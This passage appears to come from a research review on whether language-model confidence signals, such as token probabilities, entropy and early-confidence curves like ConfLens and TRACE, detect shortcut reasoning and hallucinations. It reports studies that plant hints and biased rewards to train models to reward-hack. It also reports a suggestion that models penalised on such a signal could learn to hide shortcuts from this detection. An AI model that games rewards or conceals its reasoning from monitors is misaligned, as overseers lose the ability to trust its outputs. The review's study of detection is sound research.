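To test whether larger models tell known people from strangers more reliably, the researchers taught models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" to questions about strangers. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer of these questions and gave fewer correct answers about people they had read about. The larger models did no better. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers, so the models were turning down questions about people they knew while guessing about people they didn't. The size comparison covers recall and refusal, but doesn't show how size affects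 each detector separately. One billion parameters is also small by current standards.

### Why a model that generalises will be confident

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why confidence fails here. It replaces the language model with a much simpler learner that predicts a point's label, +1 or −1, from its position on a sphere. In the two "correlation" regions, position nearly determines the label. In one, 99% of points are +1, so the best prediction is the average label, 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. In the other, it is −0.98. In the "noisy" region, labels are random and the best prediction is 0. The Brenkovs correspond to a correlation region, and people with an uninformative surname correspond to the noisy region.

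The detector uses the size of the prediction as its measure of confidence, and flags a point as a hallucination if that size is below a fixed cutoff. It works only if confidence is high for the points the learner trained on and low for new ones. The paper considers three learners, all forms of kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of similar points.

A learner that averages over individual examples is confident about new points in the correlation regions and unconfident about training points in the noisy one, so the detector makes both kinds of mistake. A learner that stores every example and predicts 0 everywhere else makes detection trivial, but it learns nothing it can apply to new cases. The most realistic learner fits every training example, including the random ones, and still predicts new points well. As its training data grows, its predictions for new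 points in the correlation regions approach ±0.98, so any cutoff below 0.98 will miss them. A model that uses a correlation to generalise can't also stay unsure wherever that correlation applies.

If the learner is fully confident about training points and about new points in the correlation regions, but unconfident about all other new points, the detector's AUROC is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of new points in the correlation regions. The AUROC falls from 0.9 when s is 20% to 0.6 when s is 80%. The researchers found the same steady decline when they trained small neural networks on this problem.

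The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The points are spread evenly over the sphere, and there are enough of them.
- The measure of similarity depends only on the difference between two points and meets certain smoothness conditions.
- The pattern to be learned is smooth enough for the learner to approximate it.
- Either the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data in a particular way, or the similarity measure has a sharp spike that lets the learner store single examples.

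The result extends to neural networks only when they are so wide that training them is equivalent to kernel regression. A large language model predicts tokens from a huge vocabulary, learns its own internal features and is trained on very uneven data, so the theorem doesn't establish that its confidence must fail to reveal shortcuts. The theorem also leaves out chain of thought, which can raise an answer's probability by itself. Even in the simple setting, it doesn't rule out a cutoff between 0.98 and 1, since the learner reproduces its training labels exactly. It also doesn't cover detectors that use more than the final prediction. The probes' failure in the experiments is evidence about one such detector but isn't part of the proof.

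### The test on real questions

Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so the researchers needed a stand-in. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each model every question ten times. They took the most common reply as the model's answer, then measured how often the names and terms in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the answer:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

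Here A is the set of articles that mention the terms in the question, and B is the set that mention the terms in the answer. If A has 1,000 articles, B has 500 and they share 100, J is 100/1,400, or about 0.07. The researchers sorted the questions into five groups by this score.

They didn't test all four models in the same way:

| Model | Measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-30B-A3B | Perplexity, entropy, windowed entropy, attention score, linear probes |
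| GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 | Stated confidence from 1 to 5, agreement among ten replies |

For the two models in the top row, every measure's AUROC for detecting wrong answers fell steadily as co-occurrence rose. In the group with the highest co-occurrence, most measures were barely better than guessing. Stated confidence and agreement rose with co-occurrence. The researchers used only these two measures for GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 because they accessed the models through a service that limited what they could record. The results therefore don't directly show that token probabilities fail for those models.

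In one question, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" has a co-occurrence score of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The researchers conclude that the model relied on the general link between the profession and the association. But Adve's name also co-occurs more with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the model may have used a true fact about her that didn't answer the question.

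### Co-occurrence can also reflect knowledge

Related names tend to appear in the same texts. Many articles mention both "Paris" and "France", for example, and a model that links them has learned a fact. If co-occurrence reflects knowledge as well as shortcuts, a model's higher confidence in names that co-occur more often could be justified.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses co-occurrence this way, looking up a claim when the two names in it never appear near each other in a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. On two sets of multi-step questions, this gave 5 to 12 percentage points more exactly correct answers than the best competing method, with three OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public. Several of the competing methods used token probability or entropy to decide when to look something up. Min and colleagues stress that co-occurrence doesn't confirm a claim,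 though its absence is a warning sign, because two names that appear together may have a different relationship from the one in the claim.

They also report a confident error that did not come from co-occurrence. A model showed low uncertainty when it named Mario Camerini as the director of a film, although the names in that claim never appeared together in the corpus. Something else must have made the name likely, perhaps a looser association or the form of the sentence.

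Raw frequency is also a weak guide to errors. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often phrases from questions and answers occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average log-probability of the answer predicted errors better than any of these counts. Answers made of very frequent phrases were often wrong, apparently because the models were repeating stock text. Frequency did sometimes add information that log-probability lacked. Combining the two left the accuracy of error detection at about 78% on one dataset of general knowledge questions, but raised it from 64% to 73% on another, where the results varied a lot between runs.

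The objection weakens the SimpleQA result but doesn't refute it. Greater knowledge would explain why confidence rises with co-occurrence, and it would make wrong answers rarer. But AUROC doesn't depend on how rare wrong answers are, so it must fall because the remaining ones are harder to tell from right answers. The test can't show why they are harder to tell apart, because a wrong answer with high co-occurrence could come from a shortcut, a false fact in the training text or a true fact about something slightly different. The synthetic experiments are better evidence of the cause because the researchers changed only ρ.

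Counts of shared articles may also miss a difference inside the model. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) reports that models store co-occurrence statistics in their middle layers and factual associations in lower layers. Models could use the factual associations in many kinds of reasoning, but the co-occurrence statistics helped with little beyond simple questions. Two answers with the same co-occurrence score, and perhaps the same probability, could therefore depend on different kinds of stored information.

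### Errors about facts the model knows

A more direct way to tell a shortcut from ignorance is to check whether the model knows the fact it failed to use. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions in which a description fits two similar scientists until a final fact rules one out. Their illustration describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may wrongly choose Einstein because his name is closely linked to relativity. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight set-ups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

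Hu and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between two paths, one from the shortcut cue to the wrong answer and one from the deciding fact to the right answer. Under their assumptions, the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's is at least about as large as the ratio of the paths' frequencies in the training text. If the shortcut path is 50 times as common, the wrong answer gets a probability of at least about 50/51, or 0.98. This would explain how a model could give a probability near 1 to an answer that contradicts a fact it has learned.

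However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the paths. This assumes much of what needs explaining, because a model that used "did not" properly would shift towards Fermi. Hu and colleagues think the assumption fits pairs that rarely appeared together in training. They measured the models' choices, not the probabilities, so the 0.98 is derived from the theory rather than observed.

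Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested whether frequency affects probability. They invented 50 pairs of people and gave three small models extra training in which a fact appeared more often with one person in each pair than with the other. As this imbalance grew, the models' preference shifted towards the person mentioned more often with the fact. At the largest imbalance, the shift in average log-probability was 0.56 for Ministral-3, 0.23 for Qwen2.5 and 0.06 for Llama-3.2. These shifts multiply the relative probability per token by about 1.8, 1.3 and 1.1. Frequency can therefore cause a preference, but these effects are far too small to make an answer look certain by themselves. However, the researchers trained only the last four blocks of each network, and ordinary training involves much more repetition.

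Tong and colleagues also tested uncertainty measures on the scientist questions, using Llama-3.1-8B. On questions where the model knew the relevant facts, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.52, and a method that compares repeated replies reached 0.59. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset where most errors came from missing or false knowledge, the values were 0.71 and 0.75. This fits the idea that uncertainty is a better sign of ignorance than of a shortcut. The comparison is indirect, though, because neither measure is the probability of the answer itself.

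The model's associations were about as strong on questions it got right as on those it got wrong. Tong and colleagues took a keyword that fitted both scientists and had the model describe each of them. The difference in how often the model mentioned the keyword for each scientist averaged 34 percentage points on questions it had got wrong and 32 points on those it had got right. The strength of an association therefore doesn't show whether it misled the model. That depends on which answer the association supports and how much weight the model gives the other evidence.

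### A preference for one pronoun

A cue can also be a general preference, unlike the link between a surname and a city. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to "him" and "her" in sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". Human annotators had labelled the pronoun that fitted the common stereotype, and the study counted a model as correct if it preferred that pronoun.

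The table shows results on one of the datasets, WinoBias, where the pronoun comes in the middle of the sentence. The last two columns give the calibration error separately for sentences the annotators labelled male and female.

| Model | Agreement with annotators | Error, labelled male | Error, labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 69% | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Falcon3-7B | 68% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
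| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 65% | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Gemma-2-9B apparently assigned high probability to male pronouns regardless of the sentence, so it was nearly always "right" on one half of the data and "wrong" on the other. On a second dataset, its calibration error was 0.33 when the sentence named an occupation and 0.36 when "someone" replaced the occupation, so the occupation probably wasn't the main cue.

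Splitting the data by the annotators' label exaggerates the problem for the other models. Suppose a model gives "him" a probability of 0.7 in every sentence and 70% of the labels are male. Its overall calibration error is zero, but the split gives an error of 0.3 for the male sentences and 0.7 for the female ones. Sabir and colleagues propose a measure, Gender-ECE, that avoids this by grouping the sentences by the pronoun the model preferred and averaging the two groups' errors. Gemma-2-9B also had the worst Gender-ECE of the six models on all three pronoun datasets.

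The study's definition of "correct" limits what it shows about shortcuts. A model that perfectly reproduced the annotators' stereotypes, with suitable probabilities, would have no calibration error, even though it relied on a stereotype every time. Gemma-2-9B scored badly because its preference differed from the annotators', and the sentences often had no factually right pronoun. The results still show that a model can assign very high probability to an answer based on a crude preference. They also show that increasing a model's size does not reliably reduce the error. The overall error on WinoBias fell from 0.43 to 0.37 between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, but rose from 0.19 to 0.22 between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-3.1.

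Sabir and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities with a standard statistical correction. They fitted it to half of the WinoBias sentences and tested it on the rest. Calibration error fell to about a third of what it had been. Gemma-2-9B's confidence dropped to around 50%, but its agreement with the annotators rose only from 52% to 55%. The correction removed the false certainty without changing how the model processes a sentence, and Sabir and colleagues warn that it does not address the underlying bias.

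## Does confidence that rises too early reveal a shortcut?

Most researchers measure answer probability once, when the model writes its answer. By then, a chain of thought has usually raised the probability close to 1, whether the reasoning produced the answer or only justified it. Some researchers measure confidence in the final answer at several points along the chain of thought. A model that copies an answer from a hint should favour it from the start, while a model that has to calculate should become confident only as the calculation proceeds. High confidence in an answer before the written reasoning could support it is called premature confidence.

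### Cutting the reasoning short

ConfLens, a method that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measures this in four steps:

1. Let the model write its whole chain of thought and its final answer.
2. Cut the chain of thought after each reasoning step, then add a marker that ends the reasoning and one that opens the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
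3. Record the probabilities of the next token and calculate their negative entropy, which serves as the confidence at that point.
4. Plot confidence against the share of the reasoning completed and compute the area under the curve.

With the sign reversed, confidence has a maximum value of zero and falls as the probability spreads out. The area under this curve describes a single solution. The AUROC is a separate measure, calculated afterwards, of how well these areas separate shortcut solutions from reasoned ones.

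Suppose a model chooses between two answer tokens, copying a hint in one solution and calculating the answer in the other. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Reasoning completed | Leading answer's probability, copied | Confidence, copied | Leading answer's probability, calculated | Confidence, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 25% | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
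| 50% | 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.70 | −0.61 |
| 75% | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.90 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.99 | −0.06 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of −0.15 for the copied answer and −0.50 for the calculated one, so a cutoff of −0.3 would flag only the copied answer. Measuring only at the end couldn't separate them, because both answers finish at 0.99.

The score covers only the first token of the answer. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, it could split its probability between 12 and 180 and still put all of it on "1" as the first token.

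Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most probable. If the probabilities of 12 and 18 change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the most probable answer changes, but the entropy is 0.50 nats both times. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) compared different models' solutions to the same question and found that even solutions with similar entropy curves could differ in which answer was most probable. A flat, low-entropy curve therefore doesn't prove that the model favored the same answer throughout.

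### Three planted shortcuts

The ConfLens study planted a shortcut in three ways to get solutions in which the shortcut was known. Two of these ways use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and is trained to favor the kind that pass an automatic check.

| Setting | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is correct | The same |
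| Implicit hint | The model trains on questions whose index number is the correct answer | The model trains on prompts that open with the correct answer, without explanation |
| Biased reward | The checker also accepts any number divisible by 5 | The checker also accepts any answer containing "2" |

The researchers tested three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B) on hard problems from a large maths collection and on a benchmark that tests program comprehension.

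In the two hint settings, they labelled an answer a shortcut if the model was right only with the hint, and faithful if the model could pass without relying on it, so both groups contain only right answers. The studies of medical questions, chemistry and scientific agents did not compare two groups of right answers in this way, which is needed to distinguish detecting heuristics from detecting errors.

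The biased-reward setting doesn't allow the same comparison, because the researchers regraded the same answers with an unbiased checker, so every shortcut answer is wrong and every faithful answer is right. In one example, the model had to find the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶. It correctly found the two contributions, 1 and 15, but instead of adding them to get 16, it answered 15, which is divisible by 5. Most of this solution is domain reasoning, and only the last step follows the bias.

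Removing a hint directly tests whether the model needed it, but can mislabel individual answers. Suppose a model ignores the hint completely and solves a problem in 60% of attempts. If researchers run it once with the hint and once without, 40% of its right answers with the hint will look like shortcuts, because the attempt without the hint failed by chance. Conversely, a model that copies the hint for a problem it could have solved will still pass when the hint is gone, so its answer will count as faithful.

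One of the paper's examples shows how hard these labels can be to interpret. In a class of 93 students, 70 take maths, 54 take a language and everyone takes at least one. The problem asks how many take only maths. With the hint, the model correctly worked out that 31 students take both and that 70 − 31 = 39 take only maths. Without the hint, it reached 39 again but switched to 28, saying that this fitted the options "typically provided" in such problems. The researchers labelled the hinted solution a shortcut. Training had clearly made the model look for a hint, but the model could also do the calculation.

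### How well early confidence found them

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models. It also includes TRACE, an earlier method that samples answers instead of using token probabilities.

| Setting | ConfLens, maths | TRACE, maths | ConfLens, code | TRACE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | 0.78–0.83 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Implicit hint | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.65–0.71 |
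| Biased reward | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.68–0.76 |

On maths, shortcut solutions usually had higher early confidence than faithful ones. Difficulty can't easily explain this in the hint settings, because the shortcut group consists of problems that the model failed without help, which should have made it less confident at the start. The hint is the likely cause. The result therefore supports the strong-association hypothesis for one kind of cue. When the prompt contains the answer, relying on it makes a model more confident.

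The signal was weaker for code, which the researchers attribute to the length of the answers. The first token's probabilities carry little information about a long answer. The signal was also weaker for models that had only begun to exploit an implicit hint, so the high AUROCs partly reflect how thoroughly training had taught the models to cheat.

The paper gives two AUROC values for one test, Qwen2.5-3B on maths with a biased reward. The value is 0.904 where the researchers compare measures of confidence and 0.928 where they compare ConfLens with other detectors. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the conclusion.

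The choice of confidence measure makes a larger difference. The researchers also replaced entropy with the probability of the correct answer, calculated as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, this measure gave an AUROC of 0.947 with implicit hints, the best result in that setting, but only 0.100 with a biased reward.

The reversal occurs because an implicit hint leads to the correct answer, whereas a biased reward leads to a wrong one. A model that copies the hint gives the correct answer a high probability from the start. In the constant-term problem, a model committed to the wrong answer, 15, gives the correct answer, 16, a low probability at every cut, while a model that reasons properly gives 16 an increasing probability. The reasoned solution then has the larger area, so the detector flags it instead of the shortcut. Reversing the score would raise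 the AUROC from 0.100 to 0.900, but users would need to know in advance that the shortcut leads to wrong answers.

They would also need the answer key. With it, they could find every shortcut answer in the biased-reward setting by grading the answers, since all the shortcut answers there are wrong. Entropy doesn't require a key because it measures commitment to any answer, right or wrong.

Stated confidence was unreliable. The researchers asked the model to predict from its partial reasoning whether it would pass the check, and used the probability it gave to "pass" as the measure of confidence. With explicit hints on code, this measure had an AUROC of 0.135, so the model usually gave shortcut solutions a lower probability of passing than faithful ones. The researchers interpret this as the model deliberately understating its confidence. But the shortcut group contains the problems that the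 model can't solve, so a simpler explanation is that it may judge its partial reasoning on them to be poor.

### TRACE

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, introduced TRACE to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the training task instead of solving it. TRACE also cuts the chain of thought short at several points and forces the model to answer. For maths problems, it samples five answers at each cut, calculates the share that would earn the reward, and takes the area under the curve of these shares. If every answer at every cut would earn the reward, the area is 1. If the shares at five equally spaced cuts are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the area is about 0.33.

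Because TRACE measures reward, it can give a high score to a model that hasn't settled on an answer. In one experiment, the checker accepted any negative number. A model calculated that some books could be arranged in 115,200 ways, then answered −115,200. Hacking models also gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early, and these would all earn the reward even if every number were different. Here TRACE detects that a model has settled on a negative answer, but not whether it has settled on a particular number. Unlike ConfLens, TRACE also requires access to the checker, including its flaw.

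Wang and colleagues used a stricter test to label whether a model relied on a hint. They replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. This catches a model that copies the hint on a problem it could have solved without it. Removing the hint would miss this case because the model could still answer correctly.

In one test, a trained Qwen2.5-3B model answered maths questions with and without hints. TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and 1 is perfect.) A much larger model that checked the chains of thought for cheating levelled off at about 0.7. On code, TRACE scored 0.6 and checking the chains of thought scored less than 0.1. However, Wang and colleagues included right answers to questions without hints in the honest group, so the test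 partly measures whether a hint was present, not just whether the model used it.

In the ConfLens study's maths comparison, TRACE was better with implicit hints in all three models, and ConfLens was better with explicit ones. On code, ConfLens had the higher AUROC in all nine comparisons, though some differences were small. It was also about 11 to 18 times faster, because it reads one set of probabilities at each cut instead of sampling repeatedly. For shortcuts like these, token probabilities seem to carry much the same information as sampled answers.

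### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Planted hints are artificial, so it matters whether premature confidence also goes with poor reasoning on ordinary questions. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They cut each chain of thought at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of the way through, and made the model answer several times at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's eventual answer, so this part of the study doesn't use token probabilities.

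The researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between confidence and position, which measures how consistently confidence rises, and called a solution prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, then split each chain of thought into single statements and checked whether each one matched the question and followed from earlier statements.

| Dataset | Flaws per solution, prematurely confident | Flaws per solution, gradually confident | Ratio |
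|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR (long puzzles and mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The association is strong on commonsense questions but slight on graduate science questions, where domain reasoning matters most. It also depends on the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 brings the two groups closer on commonsense questions, at 0.24 and 0.19, and on MuSR their order reverses at some cutoffs.

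Solutions with wrong answers tend to have more flaws, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only solutions with right answers. With a cutoff of 0.5, 12.5% of prematurely confident commonsense solutions had at least one flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. On graduate science, the figures were 64.5% and 61.0%. Answer correctness therefore doesn't fully explain the association between premature confidence and flaws on commonsense questions, but the check adds little support for that association on science.

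Some of the flaws are clear. When asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, a model wrote that murder causes going to jail rather than preventing it, then answered "go to jail". Another example is less convincing. When asked which ideas James might not like, the model wrote that he would probably favour a "control model" and chose "manual". At least 92% of the forced answers agreed with this choice at every cut. Gai and colleagues say that the answer contradicts the reasoning, but if James would probably favour the control model, it makes sense not to list it among his dislikes, so the automatic check may have flagged a sound solution.

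The measure of premature confidence also has a problem, because a correlation shows whether confidence rises but not how high it starts. A solution whose confidence rises steadily from 0.90 to 1.00 has a correlation of 1 and counts as gradually confident, even though its confidence was high from the beginning. If confidence instead wavers around 0.2 with no trend, the correlation is near zero, so the solution counts as prematurely confident even though its confidence stayed low throughout.

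The researchers also tried a weighted sum of the confidence at six cuts, with weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. This second measure mostly agreed with the first, but it has the same problem. The weights add up to zero, so any flat curve scores zero, whether confidence stays at 0.2 or at 0.95. Some of the association with flaws may therefore come from models that were confused throughout.

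Even without these problems, a flaw in the written reasoning is not the same as using a heuristic. Gai and colleagues call the flaws "logical shortcuts", but they check for misreadings, contradictions and unsupported conclusions, not for reliance on surface cues. A model could use a heuristic and write a flawless justification, or use the right principle and describe it badly.

### Training against early confidence

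Gai and colleagues also used the weighted sum as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Here they measured how often forced answers were correct, rather than how often they matched the model's own final answer. In the maths and science experiments, they used the token probability of the correct answer. If that probability rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the six cuts, the weighted sum is −0.70, and the solution gets a bonus because training subtracts the sum. A solution that has the right answer from the first cut onwards has a sum of zero and gets no bonus.

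The largest gain was on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On the harder version, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 19.1% after ordinary training and 61.1% with the penalty. The share of solutions with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and among right answers it fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. Qwen3-8B improved from 71.7% to 77.5% on science questions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of problems that a 1.5B model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more problems out of 30.

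The method discourages early commitment, but it also rewards partial progress, because a wrong solution earns a bonus if its forced answers become correct along the way. The researchers therefore ran a version that adjusted the reward only for right answers, and accuracy on the harder Countdown problems still rose by 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that discouraging early commitment can improve training on difficult problems. It doesn't show that the early answers came from heuristics, because the models could have been guessing before they were trained with the penalty.

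The trained maths model also mentioned misleading hints somewhat more often, though most of its solutions still left them out. It mentioned them in 22.2% of its solutions to AIME problems, up from 15.2%, and in 8.2% of its solutions to a set of school-level problems with harder numbers, up from 5.4%.

Training against the signal could make it less useful for detection. Wang and colleagues expect that a model penalised for a high TRACE score would learn to delay any visible sign of the shortcut until the chain of thought was complete, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a gradual curve from such a model would be weaker evidence of reasoning.

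### Committing to a wrong path

A model can also commit early to a mistake without any hint. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways reasoning goes wrong: committed failure, where the model takes a wrong path early and sticks to it, and persistent uncertainty, where it stays unsure throughout.

They measured the uncertainty of ordinary tokens in the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of a solution, rather than forcing early answers. Their measures were entropy, the gap between the two most likely tokens and three similar quantities. A logistic regression used these values to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They classified a case as committed failure if an early part of the solution predicted errors better than the whole, and as persistent uncertainty if the whole solution predicted them best.

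Fourteen of the 23 combinations of model and dataset showed committed failure, and the other nine showed persistent uncertainty. Some combinations covered only questions of one difficulty level. Committed failure was clearest for Gemma4-31B on programming problems, and persistent uncertainty was clearest for Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths.

Across the 14 committed cases, the best early part of the solution improved PR-AUC over the whole solution by an average of only 0.013. PR-AUC summarises what share of the flagged answers are really wrong as the detector catches more of the errors. Thoria and colleagues report an improvement in all 14 cases, but this follows from their definition, since they counted a case as committed only if an early part did better. Choosing the best of several lengths also makes a small improvement likely even when the true difference is zero.

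The distinction is still useful in principle. If a model commits to the same wrong path every time, repeated samples will agree on the wrong answer, and that agreement can be mistaken for knowledge. In a test on graduate science questions, however, agreement among 15 samples predicted errors much better than token uncertainty from one solution, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. This held for all three models, including the one Thoria and colleagues classified as showing committed failure. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, but with only 198 questions, chance could explain each of these gains.

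Thoria and colleagues label wrong answers rather than shortcuts, so their proposed categories describe when an error becomes predictable but not whether a heuristic caused it.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the chains of thought of five open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, at every tenth of their length and recorded the probability of each answer letter. As the models were given more of their reasoning, accuracy on graduate science questions rose from 31–42% to 49–73%, and the probability of the eventual answer rose too.

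Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank for most of the models as the reasoning continued. A gradual rise in confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. On the graduate science questions, 7% to 11% of answers were right before any reasoning and wrong after it.

Ballon and colleagues then checked whether the content of the reasoning mattered. The models' own reasoning improved accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points. The same number of random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points, and reasoning about a different question changed it by −18 to +3. Shuffling the tokens of the original reasoning left a gain of at most 11 points. On these benchmarks, then, the reasoning usually contributes to the answer, and a rising curve partly reflects that contribution.

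Forced answers can also be misleading because a change in confidence at a cut can come from formatting. Qwen3-8B wrote a formatting command for putting an answer in a box in 27% of its chains of thought. This made it more likely to give "A" as its forced answer, and its accuracy fell between the 90% and 100% points.

### Early confidence without a shortcut

Premature confidence is a useful sign of a shortcut only if good answers rarely show the same pattern. Good answers to easy questions can show it. A model that has memorised the capital of France doesn't need a chain of thought to become confident in "Paris", and writing a long explanation before the answer doesn't mean that it used a shortcut.

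In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They made the models answer partway through their reasoning and also probed their internal activity. The final answer was available much earlier on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, than on harder graduate science questions that need several steps. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. They call the unnecessary reasoning "performative". These results show that early answers can be about as accurate as late ones, but not how the model reached them.

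Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested 16 open models on three sets of maths problems and one of science questions, and found that more accurate models tended to commit to an answer earlier. They counted a model as committed once a single answer reached 80% of its samples and stayed there until the end. The most accurate combinations of model and task averaged 79% accuracy and committed about half a standard deviation earlier than was typical for the task. The combinations with the shortest chains of thought averaged 19% accuracy and committed later than usual. Models trained to follow instructions also committed earlier, and were more accurate, than versions without that training.

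These comparisons are between models, so within a single model, early answers could still contain more shortcuts than late ones. But they show that a cutoff set on a weak model could flag a large share of a strong model's good answers. Gai and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models were more often prematurely confident on chemistry questions, even before reinforcement learning. They treat this as a defect that grows with size, but larger models also know more chemistry, which may explain their early confidence.

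The methods also differ. ConfLens, TRACE, and Gai and colleagues force an immediate answer, while Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues let the model continue its reasoning 16 times from each cut. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It might answer 398, 408 or 418 if forced to answer at the start, but reach 408 in all 16 attempts if it can finish its working. The second method would then measure complete commitment before the model has calculated anything. This early commitment would mean that the model has a reliable procedure, which is close to the opposite of a shortcut.

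Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE has similar limits. They designed it for tasks that can't be solved without extended reasoning, and they note that a model may guess from the options in a multiple-choice question. They add that training can teach a model to keep writing after it has settled on the right answer, which makes commitment look earlier as a share of the longer text. They suggest correcting for this by measuring the same model on clean questions.

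An example with invented numbers shows how much recalled answers could weaken the signal. Suppose a test has 500 answers copied from hints and 500 calculated ones, and early confidence appears in 80% of the copied answers and 10% of the calculated ones. Flagging early confidence has an AUROC of 0.85, and 89% of the flagged answers are copied. Now suppose that 1,000 answers in ordinary use consist of 100 from heuristics, 300 from recalled facts and 600 from calculation. If early confidence appears in 80% of both the heuristic and recalled answers, and still in 10% of the calculated ones, the AUROC falls to 0.73. Of the 380 flagged answers, 80 (21%) come from heuristics and 240 from recalled facts.

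### From planted hints to learned heuristics

It is also uncertain whether heuristics that a model learns within a subject behave like planted hints. They could, because the model can use the fame of the Danube as soon as it reads the question, just as it can use a hint. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, the Qwen3 models that seemed to choose an answer first and justify it later may have become confident too early in this way.

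But most cues only favour an answer, whereas a hint states it. If the Danube's fame gives "Danube" a probability of 0.6 at the start, the first forced answer will look uncertain. The probability may then rise as the model writes numbers that support its choice, producing the same curve as a real calculation. A model can also switch to a heuristic halfway through its reasoning. For example, it might analyse the forces in a physics problem correctly and then choose a formula because it looks familiar.

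The table shows the curve that each source of an answer would probably produce.

| Source of the answer | Early confidence | Would ConfLens flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied hint | High | Yes |
| Strong association, such as a famous riddle's usual answer | High | Yes |
| Weak cue, such as a small difference in fame | Low, then rising | Probably not |
| Heuristic that enters partway through | Low, then rising suddenly | Probably not |
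| Recalled fact | High | Yes, wrongly |
| Calculation | Low, then rising | No |

Learned heuristics are also harder to label than hints in a prompt, because researchers can't remove the Danube's fame from a trained model the way they can delete a hint. They could use less famous rivers, but that would also change the information the model has about the rivers.

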